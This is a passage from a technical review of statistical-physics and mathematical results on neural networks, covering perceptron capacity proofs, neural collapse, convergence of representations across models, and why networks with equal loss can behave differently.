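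Dynamical mean-field theory describes how training reaches a solution, which neither method above does. It applies the cavity idea by following one weight over time. The rest of the network acts on this weight as Gaussian noise and as a delayed reaction to the weight's past movements. The noise correlations and the strength of the reaction depend on how typical weights move, so all three have to be solved for together. The feature-learning equations of Bordelon and Pehlevan have this structure. The probabilities of all possible training histories sum to 1, so there is no log Z to average and no need for replicas. The unproved step is usually the claim that a single set of correlations and reactions dominates as the system grows.

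### The spin glass that corrected the method

In 1975, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used replica symmetry to solve a spin glass in which every pair of spins has a random coupling. Their solution gave an entropy of −1/(2π), or about −0.16, per spin at zero temperature. This is impossible, because the entropy of a system of discrete spins is the logarithm of a number of states and cannot be negative. The lowest energy they calculated was only about 5 percent too low, so the error was hard to detect from the energy alone.

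Around 1980, Parisi replaced the symmetry assumption by dividing the replicas into groups, the groups into smaller groups, and so on without end, so that pairs of replicas have many different overlaps. Guerra proved in 2003 that Parisi's formula bounds the true value on one side, and Talagrand proved the matching bound in 2006. Their proofs don't take the number of replicas to zero, so they confirm Parisi's answer without justifying the steps that led to it.

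Gardner and Derrida's 1988 replica-symmetric calculation also overestimated the capacity of the binary perceptron. It gave 4/π, or about 1.27 patterns per weight, but when there are more patterns than weights, the average number of solutions tends to zero, so solutions almost never exist. The entropy in the same calculation becomes negative at a lower number of patterns, and Krauth and Mézard took the point where it reaches zero as the capacity.

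### Proving the number 0.833

If the weights can be any real numbers with a fixed sum of squares, finding them is a convex problem, and Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved the predicted capacity in 2003. The problem is much harder when each weight must be 1 or −1. For years, the best result for this binary perceptron was that its capacity lies between an unspecified positive constant and a number below 1. Building on Talagrand's work, Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues proved the symmetric formula only for small α in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*.

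Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved a lower bound using the inequality

P(Z > 0) ≥ (E[Z])²/E[Z²].

The bound gives nothing useful when applied directly, because rare pattern sets make E[Z²] far larger than (E[Z])². Ding and Sun therefore ran an algorithm that estimates the average solution, treated its output as known, and counted only solutions with prescribed overlaps with that output. They proved that any α below the predicted value is achievable with a probability that stays above a positive constant as N grows. The proof assumes that an explicit function of one variable is negative everywhere except at two points, which Ding and Sun checked by numerical integration without rigorous error bounds. *Sharp threshold* results by Xu and by Nakajima and Sun later raised the probability to nearly 1.

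Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved the matching upper bound. An upper bound must account for every solution, so he needed a different method. He fixed a candidate for the average solution, then generated patterns consistent with it, and showed that an event that is very unlikely in this artificial model is also unlikely in the original. His theorem assumes that an explicit function of two variables is never positive, which he supports with plots but does not prove. Huang cites another result that proves an upper bound of 0.847 without such a condition.

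*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) claims to verify both conditions using computer arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, and to place the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. AI models largely developed the proof, and nobody has yet independently reproduced or peer-reviewed it. If the proof is correct, it establishes the prediction Krauth and Mézard made 37 years earlier.

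The theorem would also be a universality result, because it covers any fixed distribution of independent pattern entries with mean 0, variance 1 and sufficiently thin tails, including coin flips. The universality does not extend to the choice of weights, since allowing real-valued weights raises the capacity from 0.833 to 2.

An OpenAI preprint of September 2026 also contains a claimed proof of a more general formula, for perceptrons with a wider range of storage rules. Franchini and colleagues show that their cavity calculation agrees with this formula. The preprint is in OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics, and outside experts have not reviewed all of that work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

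### Learning a rule and following the training

Barbier and colleagues (2019) proved the replica formulas for generalized linear models, in which each label depends on a single weighted sum of random inputs with hidden weights. Their theorem gives the lowest error any method can achieve when the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension and the learner knows how the data were generated.

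Replica symmetry holds in this setting because, given the data, the hidden vector has the same distribution as a random draw from the learner's posterior (the distribution over weights that the data leave possible). The overlap between two posterior draws therefore has the same distribution as the overlap between one draw and the truth. Mathematicians have used this identity to prove that the overlap settles to a single value.

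The theorem concerns the best possible learner, which can do far better than a practical one. For hidden weights of 1 and −1 and noiseless yes/no labels, the optimal error drops to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight. The efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analysed needs about 1.49 examples per weight to reach zero error.

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2021) proved dynamical mean-field equations for a class of gradient flows. Gerbelot and colleagues (2022) did so for discrete algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent with large batches and momentum methods. Celentano and colleagues assume that the inputs have independent entries from any distribution with thin tails, and that the number of trained weight vectors and the training time stay fixed as the dimension grows. The equations describe the learned weights statistically and can cover small networks that learn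 features. But most modern networks have wide hidden layers, unlike a network with a fixed number of neurons and a growing input dimension.

### Networks as wide as their inputs

Current research is on extensive-width networks, whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, so the number of weights grows as d². Most papers use a teacher-student setting. A random network, the teacher, labels Gaussian inputs, and a Bayesian learner with the same architecture averages over all weights that fit the examples.

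*Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) gives formulas for the best possible error on deep teacher networks when the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension d. It concludes that kernel methods achieve this error, so feature learning gives no advantage. The formulas rest on a conjectured Gaussian equivalence for deep networks. The paper also presents evidence that neural networks learn features and outperform kernel methods when the number of examples is proportional to d², but it does not give a quantitative theory of this.

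Maillard and colleagues solved one such case in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024). Their networks have one hidden layer and square each neuron's input. With m neurons and incoming weights uᵢ, the output is

(1/m) Σᵢ (uᵢ·x)² = xᵀSx, where S = (1/m) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

so each example provides one linear equation about the matrix S. For d = 200 and m = 100, S has 15,050 free parameters, which is roughly how many noiseless examples one would expect to need. Rotating the uᵢ into one another leaves S unchanged, so even a learner that predicts perfectly cannot identify the teacher's neurons from the outputs alone. Maillard and colleagues derived their error formula with methods from physics, and Xu, Maillard and colleagues proved it in 2025.

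There is still no proof for other activation functions. In 2025, Barbier and colleagues gave an approximate theory for networks with one hidden layer that predicts two phases. With fewer examples, in what they call the universal phase, the learner picks up only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error is the same for every weight distribution. With more examples, its neurons align with individual teacher neurons, its error falls faster, and the universality ends because the error depends on the weight distribution.

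Barbier and colleagues extended the theory to deeper networks in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), which predicts that alignment spreads from the early layers to the later ones. They checked the predictions against simulations, but practical algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions that the theory also predicts. The alignment result is a non-rigorous derivation for an optimal learner, and it gives no guarantee for gradient descent.

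### A spin-glass theorem applied to the wrong model

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska and colleagues (2015) applied a theorem about spin glasses to deep networks. The theorem, by Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý, counts the critical points of a spherical spin glass, where the slope of its energy is zero. In a large system, nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, while higher critical points are mostly saddles with many downhill directions. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that the local minima of a large network should be about equally good.

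Choromanska and colleagues write a ReLU network's output as a sum over paths from an input to the output. Each path whose neurons are all active contributes its input value times the weights along it. The sum becomes a spin glass if each path has its own independent Gaussian input, whether a path is active does not depend on the data, and the weights satisfy further conditions. Real networks violate the first two assumptions badly. A network with 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons has about 123 million paths to each output, but those paths share just 3,072 input values. If a neuron is inactive, all the paths through it are inactive. They acknowledged that some of the assumptions were unrealistic and posed removing them as an open problem.

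They also trained many small networks on images of digits and found that the spread in test loss shrank as the networks grew. This agrees with the spin-glass picture but is weak evidence for it, because the feature-learning limit also predicts that wide networks with different starting weights converge to the same loss. The Hessian is a more specific test. At a critical point of the spin glass, the Hessian's eigenvalues follow a shifted semicircle, whereas trained classifiers have the bulk and outliers described earlier.

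The theorem is already correct, and the error comes from treating a network as a spin glass, so a more rigorous proof would not help. The extensive-width theories, by contrast, model trained hidden layers and individual neurons, but parts of their derivations are unproved. Simulating the same models can expose mistakes in the derivations, but it cannot test the unrealistic assumptions that images are Gaussian and that labels come from a random network. A prediction about real networks therefore needs evidence that the method is reliable and that the model is realistic.

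## Mathematical results about learned features and functions

Most of the observables so far average over weights, neurons or inputs. Hidden representations are harder to compare, because two networks can store the same information in different coordinates. For example, swapping two neurons along with their weights reorders the hidden activations but does not change the output. Results about representations therefore describe agreement up to some transformation, such as a rotation, and the choice of transformation determines which findings carry over to another network.

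### The geometry of neural collapse

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each input into a feature vector, and the output layer scores each class by multiplying that vector by the class's weight vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers well past the point where they fit almost every training label. Four changes, which they call neural collapse, occurred together:

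1. The feature vectors of all training images in a class converged to their average, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall average, became equally long and equally far apart, with the widest possible angles between them.
3. The weight vectors of the output layer lined up with the class means.
4. The network came to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The arrangement in item 2 is a simplex. Three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The squared length of the sum of K unit vectors is K + K(K − 1)c, where c is the average cosine between pairs. This length cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). In the simplex, the cosine between every pair equals this bound. With ten classes, the angle between any two class means is about 96 degrees.

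Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three architectures and seven datasets with classes of equal size, and observed the same pattern in all of them. Zhu, Ding and colleagues explain this pattern in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) with a model that omits everything below the last hidden layer. The model treats each training example's feature vector as a free variable and minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus penalties on the squared lengths of the features and the output weights.

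In this model, the first change follows from convexity. If the output weights are fixed, the loss is the same function of the feature vector for every example in a class, and that function has a single minimum, so all examples in the class end up with the same vector. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the classes are equally large and the feature dimension is at least K, every global minimum is a simplex with matching output weights. If the dimension exceeds K, the loss also has no other local minima, so any method that escapes saddle points will find a simplex. In experiments, a standard image classifier reached neural collapse with three quite different optimizers.

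This result about features is possible because the loss treats all classes alike and the model contains no images. For the same reason, it determines how the class means are arranged but not which inputs belong together. The angle between the means for "cat" and "dog" is the same as the angle between those for "cat" and "truck". Zhu and colleagues also found neural collapse in networks trained on random labels, so the geometry can't show whether a network has learned anything about its images. The model also doesn't describe new inputs, because its features exist only for the training set, as *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) points out.

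Language models usually don't meet the theorem's conditions. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the usual requirements include that the number of classes is at most the feature dimension plus one, that classes are equally common, and that training continues past zero error. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need a width of at least 49,999 to form a simplex. Its tokens also differ greatly in frequency, and it cannot reach zero error on unpredictable text.

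### Matching layers without matching neurons

In the mean-field limit, the neurons of a layer behave as independent draws from one distribution. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, use this idea to explain why separately trained networks can have similar representations. Suppose two networks of width n draw their first-layer weights from the same distribution. The inner product of a network's hidden vectors for inputs x and x′ is

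(1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′).

By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the same value in both networks. For the earlier example of ReLU neurons and two perpendicular inputs, the limit is 1/(2π), or about 0.159. At width 1,000, a single network typically differs from this limit by about 0.015.

If all the inner products agree, the hidden vectors of the two networks differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Guth and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference left after the best rotation is at most of order n^(−η), where

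η = (α − 1)/(2(2α − 1))

and the eigenvalues of the features' covariance fall as k^(−α). At α = 2, η is 1/6, so halving the bound takes 64 times the width, although they suspect that the true rate is faster.

The exponent η does not depend on the input dimension. Matching individual neurons between the two networks is much harder. Guth and colleagues cite a result in which the error after the best one-to-one matching shrinks more slowly when the input dimension is higher. Two layers can therefore agree closely as a whole even if a neuron in one has no close counterpart in the other.

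For deeper networks, Guth and colleagues assume that each layer's weights are drawn from a fixed distribution and rotated to match the activations of the layer below. Under this assumption, they prove that the inner products in every layer, and the outputs, converge as width grows. The theorem does not show that training produces such weights. The evidence for that comes from image classifiers with fixed spatial filters, in which training changes only how channels combine. The learned weights were approximately Gaussian, and new random networks with the same weight covariances reached comparable accuracy when they were wide enough. Guth and colleagues consider the Gaussian version too restrictive to describe all trained networks.

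In the Gaussian version, the learned features are the main directions of the weight covariance, and the individual neurons are random. The directions depend on the task. Simon and colleagues describe an empirical rule, found by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, that links them to the learned function f:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over inputs of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ,

where W₁ contains the first-layer weights. The first layer thus responds most strongly to the input directions that affect the output most. The rule is inexact and only partly explained, but it often predicts the top eigenvectors of W₁ᵀW₁ well. It relates a network's features to its function, so it can hold in two networks with entirely different features.

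### When step size selects the representation

Guth and colleagues compare networks with the same weight distribution. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove agreement between networks with different widths, depths and input formats, but only for linear layers. They place the trainable layers between two frozen matrices that represent the rest of the network.

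A small example shows what the proof has to overcome. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with variance 1, and let the two labels be x₁ and x₂, each with independent noise of equal variance added. Network A receives (x₁, x₂) and network B receives (x₁, 4x₂). Each has two hidden neurons and no activation function. In either network, the hidden layer can hold (ax₁, bx₂) for any nonzero a and b, because the output layer can undo the scaling. All these solutions have the same loss, but most pairs of them give the two networks different representations.

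Stochastic gradient descent takes steps of finite size. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty to the loss equal to the learning rate times the average squared length of the gradient for a single example. In the example, the penalty is proportional to

2(a² + b²) + c(1/a² + 1/b²),

where c is the average squared length of the input, 2 for network A and 17 for network B. The minimum is at a = b in both cases, so both networks represent x₁ and x₂ in equal proportions. Weight decay would choose differently. If it were the only penalty, network B would represent them as (x₁, 2x₂).

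The general theorem states that at any global minimum of the loss with this penalty, in the limit of small learning rates, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. It assumes that both networks are wide enough to represent the target, that they train on the same labels, and that the label noise is independent of the inputs. It does not prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches such a minimum.

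Ziyin and Chuang list several things that break the agreement, including the weight decay in the example, transformed labels, and data with features that only one network receives. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps also breaks it, because the solution then retains information about the initial weights. Even with ordinary steps, the matching solution can be so sharp that the edge of stability prevents training from reaching it. The neural collapse theorem depends on weight decay, so the two theorems describe different training conditions.

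### Features that the outputs determine

Identifiability theorems state when data and a training objective determine a representation. The basic argument applies to the last hidden layer. Suppose two classifiers give the same class probabilities for every input. Their scores then differ only by an amount that is the same for all classes, and subtracting each input's average score removes it. Apart from a constant shift, this leaves

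W f(x) = W′ f′(x),

where f and f′ are the feature vectors and W and W′ are the output weights after the same subtraction. If the columns of W are linearly independent, this equation can be solved for f(x), which is therefore a fixed linear map of f′(x) plus a constant. The condition requires more classes than feature dimensions, so it excludes the case that Zhu and colleagues study.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) assumes that hidden variables generate the data in a specified way. It concludes that, for almost any classification task, a classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss recovers those variables up to a linear map. The result applies to the best possible classifier, and a network trained on finite data may not come close to it.

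If two networks' representations agree up to a linear map, any feature that a linear probe can read from one can also be read from the other with a linear probe. But a linear map can stretch one direction by a factor of 100, which changes the distances between inputs and can change which inputs are close together.

### What measurements of convergence show

These theorems do not cover an image model and a language model trained on different data. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of such models nevertheless become more similar as the models improve. They gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared the resulting representations.

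*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. It used two main kinds of similarity measure. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the inner products between items and equals 1 when two representations match up to rotation and scale. Neighbourhood overlap is the average share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common.

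Even unrelated representations can have a high CKA. For independent Gaussian features of dimension d on n items, CKA is approximately d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when d = n and 0.89 when d = 8n, the largest ratio in the study. The expected neighbourhood overlap between unrelated representations is about 1 percent (10/1,023) at any width. The original procedure also reports the highest similarity over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs.

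Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by randomly reassigning captions to images, repeating the whole calculation, including the search over layers, and counting only the similarity above a level that the random pairings rarely exceeded. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. Further tests suggested that better models are more alike in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between those items.

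The theorems do not explain this pattern. Guth and colleagues, and Ziyin and Chuang, prove agreement up to rotation, which would preserve distances as well as neighbours. The identifiability results allow linear maps that may preserve neither. Gröger and colleagues consider the cause of the agreement on neighbours an open question.

### Why diffusion models produce the same images

The outputs of two networks can be compared directly, without first aligning them by a rotation or other linear map. Diffusion models with different architectures can turn the same noise into near-identical images, a result that Simon and colleagues credit to Zhang and colleagues (2024). Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024) found the same agreement between models trained on separate sets of images, provided the sets were large enough.

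The training objective explains part of this. A diffusion model learns to estimate an original image from a noisy copy, with squared error as the loss. The best estimate is the average of all the originals that could have produced the copy, weighted by their probabilities given the copy. Suppose an image is a single pixel, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The best estimate for a noisy value x is tanh(x/σ²). Gaussian noise can produce any value of x, so two networks that reach the minimum loss must agree on every input. A classifier's training data, by contrast, leave its outputs on most possible inputs unconstrained.

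This argument assumes that the networks have learned the true distribution of images. With a finite training set, the denoiser with the lowest training loss averages only the training images, and a model that used it would reproduce those images. Two models trained on separate sets would therefore generate different images. With large training sets, they generate similar ones instead, so both networks must depart from that minimum in similar ways.

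Kamb and Ganguli (2025) calculate the best denoiser under two constraints that convolutional networks satisfy: each output pixel depends only on a nearby patch of the input, and the same rule applies at every position. This denoiser can combine patches from different training images into new images. According to Simon and colleagues, assumptions like these give accurate quantitative predictions of how diffusion models behave. But one of the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was a transformer, whose attention layers can use the whole image, so built-in locality cannot fully explain the agreement. The statistics of natural images may account for the rest.

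### Modular addition

Modular addition is simple enough for researchers to work out the algorithm that a trained network uses. The inputs are two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, which is usually prime. Let ω = 2πk/p for some whole number k, called the frequency. The function cos(ω(a + b − c)) is largest when c is the correct answer, so a network can solve the task by calculating this function for one or more frequencies.

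A neuron that squares its input does most of the work:

(cos ωa + cos ωb)² = cos²ωa + cos²ωb + cos ω(a + b) + cos ω(a − b).

The third term is the useful one, and a combination of neurons with shifted cosines cancels the others. Morwani and colleagues (2023) studied the margin of networks with one hidden layer of such neurons. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of a wrong one. They proved that a wide enough network with weights of fixed total size reaches the largest possible margin only if each neuron uses cosines of a single frequency and all frequencies appear across the network. The theorem can specify the features exactly because the task has an exact algebraic structure and the training data can include every possible input.

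Trained networks agree less than this theorem might suggest. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms for adding a and b modulo p in small transformers. Both represent each number n as the point (cos ωn, sin ωn) on a circle. One multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the angle ω(a + b). The other averages the two points, which gives a point at distance |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| from the centre, so its signal is weak when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For p = 59, a = 0 and b = 29, the distance is 0.03 at frequency 1 but above 0.99 at frequency 2, so a network can compensate by using several frequencies. The two algorithms can give the same answer for every input, and changes in the architecture or the initial weights can determine which one a network learns.

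Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a class of algebraic tasks that includes modular addition. The networks consistently used features from the same mathematical family, which for modular addition means cosines and sines, but the specific features they used varied between architectures and random seeds.

A symmetry of the task helps explain the variation. Multiplying a, b and the answer by the same nonzero number, and taking remainders, turns every correct sum into another correct sum but changes the frequencies. The complete task therefore favours no frequency over another, and the random initial weights can determine which ones a network learns. For p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies. If two networks each use five frequencies picked at random, they have none in common about 36 percent of the time. Such networks also do not reach the maximum margin, which requires all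 29 frequencies. A researcher who has analysed one network can expect to find cosines and sines in the other, but has to examine its weights and activations to learn which frequencies it uses and how it combines them.

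## Why equal loss does not mean equal behaviour

Networks that learn modular addition can give the same answer to every input but compute it with different frequencies or a different algorithm. Equal loss is a weaker condition than equal answers, because networks with the same loss can answer differently. This matters for forecasting because scaling laws can predict a large language model's loss before training, and a forecaster may want to infer the model's behaviour from it.

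### The argument

The case against this inference has four steps:

1. The loss is an average over inputs drawn from one distribution.
2. Many different functions have the same average.
3. The behaviour of interest may occur on few of those inputs, or only on inputs that the distribution does not contain.
4. Therefore two networks with equal loss can differ in that behaviour.

Suppose two image classifiers each label 90 percent of the test images correctly. If they give the same wrong labels to the same images, they never disagree. If they mislabel entirely different images, they disagree on 20 percent of the test set. That is the maximum, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree.

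Step 3 depends on the behaviour. Suppose two language models differ on only one token in a million, to which one model gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.00004. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the models' losses differ by about 10 nats on that token and by 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001 nats, on average. The scaling formulas fitted to AdamW and Muon had typical errors 300 to 500 times larger than this average difference. If the reducible loss is 0.5 nats and is inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of training text, 0.006 percent more text lowers the loss by the same 0.00001 nats. Yet if a service processes a billion tokens of similar text a day, the affected token would appear about 1,000 times in that text.

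A very low loss does constrain behaviour in rare contexts. The reducible loss is the average, over all contexts, of a non-negative gap between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. If this average is ε, then the average gap on a set of contexts that makes up a fraction p of the data is at most ε/p. For ε = 0.5 and p = one in a million, the bound is 500,000 nats, which is too weak to be useful. Guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.1 nats on those contexts requires ε = 10⁻⁷, which under the cube-root law takes about 10²⁰ times as much data as ε = 0.5. For contexts that never occur in the data, p is zero, so even zero reducible loss guarantees nothing.

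These are worst cases, and training does not select for the worst function with a given loss. It takes experiments to find out how much networks with equal loss differ in practice.

### Copies that match on the test set

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

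The researchers then used a diagnostic dataset designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across the 100 copies, where guessing would score 50 percent. Accuracy varied much less in most other categories of the dataset.

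The copies seem to have learned different strategies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntactic features, while the others mostly ignored word order. The paper cites work by Juneja and colleagues in which the two groups lay in separate basins of the loss landscape (low-loss regions with higher loss between them).

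*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper distinguishes flaws caused by underspecification from flaws that the training data reward. For example, a skin-lesion classifier may rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, because the marks predict the diagnosis in the training images. Every good classifier trained on those images should then have the same flaw, whereas flaws caused by underspecification vary between models trained by the same procedure.

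The paper's main vision experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, that differed only in their final stage of training. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, and the share of images on which two copies disagree. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

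| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 disagreement | BiT accuracy | BiT disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (as in training) | 75.9% (0.1) | 16.0% | 86.2% (0.1) | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | – | 55.5% (0.8) | – |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | – | 46.2% (1.9) | – |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 50.9% | 52.0% (0.5) | 25.3% |

Across the ResNet-50 copies, accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, the copies had almost equal accuracy, but any two of them disagreed on half the images, so equal average accuracy on a stress test does not prove equal behaviour either.

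D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical systems. They trained ten copies of a classifier that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was nearly identical for two of the copies on images from the four camera types used in training, but clearly different on images from a fifth.

### The disagreement rate is itself predictable

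Two classifiers with 90 percent accuracy could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of test images, but real networks fall in a much narrower range. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and hyperparameters. The share of test images on which the two networks disagreed was close to the test error of either one. For pairs trained on the same data with different seeds, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Two such networks with 90 percent accuracy should therefore disagree on roughly 8 to 10 percent of images.

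Jiang and colleagues also prove that the two rates are equal under a calibration condition. In the simplest case, with a single input, suppose that a share q_k of the networks from many training runs choose class k, and that the ensemble is calibrated, so that class k is correct with probability q_k. A random network is then right with probability Σq_k². Two random networks agree with the same probability, because the true label has the same distribution as a network's choice. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, both the error and the disagreement rate are 18 percent. The theorem requires calibration only on average over the data, and it gives equality only on average over training runs.

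The rule that two networks disagree about as often as each one errs assumes a calibrated ensemble, and ensembles are not always calibrated. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT had an error of about 16 percent, but two copies disagreed on only 6.9 percent of examples. In a calibrated ensemble, at least one network almost always chooses the correct label, but all 100 copies were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, some of which are arguably mislabelled. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the disagreement rate on ImageNet was about two thirds of the error for ResNet-50 and under half for BiT. Starting from shared pretrained weights may lead networks to the same mistakes, although Jiang and colleagues found that the rule often held better for pretrained classifiers than for others when they were tested on a different style of picture. The rule still failed for three combinations of training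 and test style, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

The disagreement rate is an aggregate observable, so it gives the fraction of inputs that two copies of a network will treat differently, but not which inputs those are. If the copies disagree on 8 percent of inputs, those could be borderline pictures of cats or every picture from one hospital.

### Jumps in ability and the choice of metric

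The loss of language models falls smoothly with size, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the objection, accuracy and exact-match scores can jump while the probabilities a model assigns to individual tokens change smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is correct with probability p¹⁰, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 0.1 percent to 11 and then 60 percent.

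In reply to this objection, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) argues that a smooth metric can measure the wrong thing. One example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, so lower is better. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, half as much, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that jumps remain under other metrics on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

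Even where the objection is right, it helps a forecaster less than it seems to, because it concerns the loss on one task, which changes smoothly, whereas a scaling law predicts the loss averaged over all text. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), conclude that abilities appear when the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point. If this were exact, a loss forecast would also predict when an ability appears.

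### Abilities that only some copies acquire

Experiments with many random seeds suggest that a single tipping point is too simple an account of how abilities emerge. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, using examples of length up to 35, and tested them at length 40. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that did well at length 40 and one that did badly. As model size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the seed. Models with a single layer never learned to add at length 40, although their accuracy was perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

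The exact-match metric did not cause the split. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

They then studied Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Training many such models from scratch would cost too much, so they made 80 copies of a model with about 500 million weights, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and trained the copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, some copies stayed near zero and the rest scored at least 25 percent, which is the score for guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around 25 percent or higher. At 10 percent, the test loss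 also fell into separate groups, but the training loss had a single smooth peak, so its distribution did not show that there were two kinds of model.

The reset copies stand in for independent training runs, and they may vary more or less than models trained separately from the start. Most of the ability they gained or failed to gain was also a matter of format. But the experiment shows that a skill can depend on the seed in a real language model, and that averaging over seeds can hide this. Wang also notes that when outcomes vary between runs, the average loss curve can fall at a different rate from a typical run's.

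### Equal loss with different hidden layers

Networks with similar losses can also differ internally. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, trained transformers with feedforward layers of eight different widths and measured how many directions those layers' activations use. Their main measure, the hard rank, is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance. It equals 100 if 100 directions have equal variance, but only about 4 if one of them has half the variance and the other 99 share the rest equally.

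One experiment compared models trained for 12,000 steps with AdamW and models trained for 6,000 steps with Dion, an optimizer related to Muon. The version of Dion used restricts each update to a small number of directions. At every width the two had nearly the same perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. The largest gap was less than one point on values of about 30, or about 0.03 nats of loss. Yet the hard rank grew as width^0.50 under Dion and as width^0.03 under AdamW. Making the layer eight times wider multiplied the hard rank by about 2.8 under Dion and left it almost unchanged under AdamW. A power law did not fit the AdamW results at all.

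Volkova and colleagues found that one set of loss exponents can fit several optimizers. Jha and Reagen's result suggests that optimizers could share a law for the loss without sharing one for representations. Jha and Reagen used one seed per setting and modest-sized models (about 160 million weights at the standard width), and they trained the AdamW models on twice as much text. They also did not test whether the difference in rank changes how the models behave.

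### Whether more data narrows the choice

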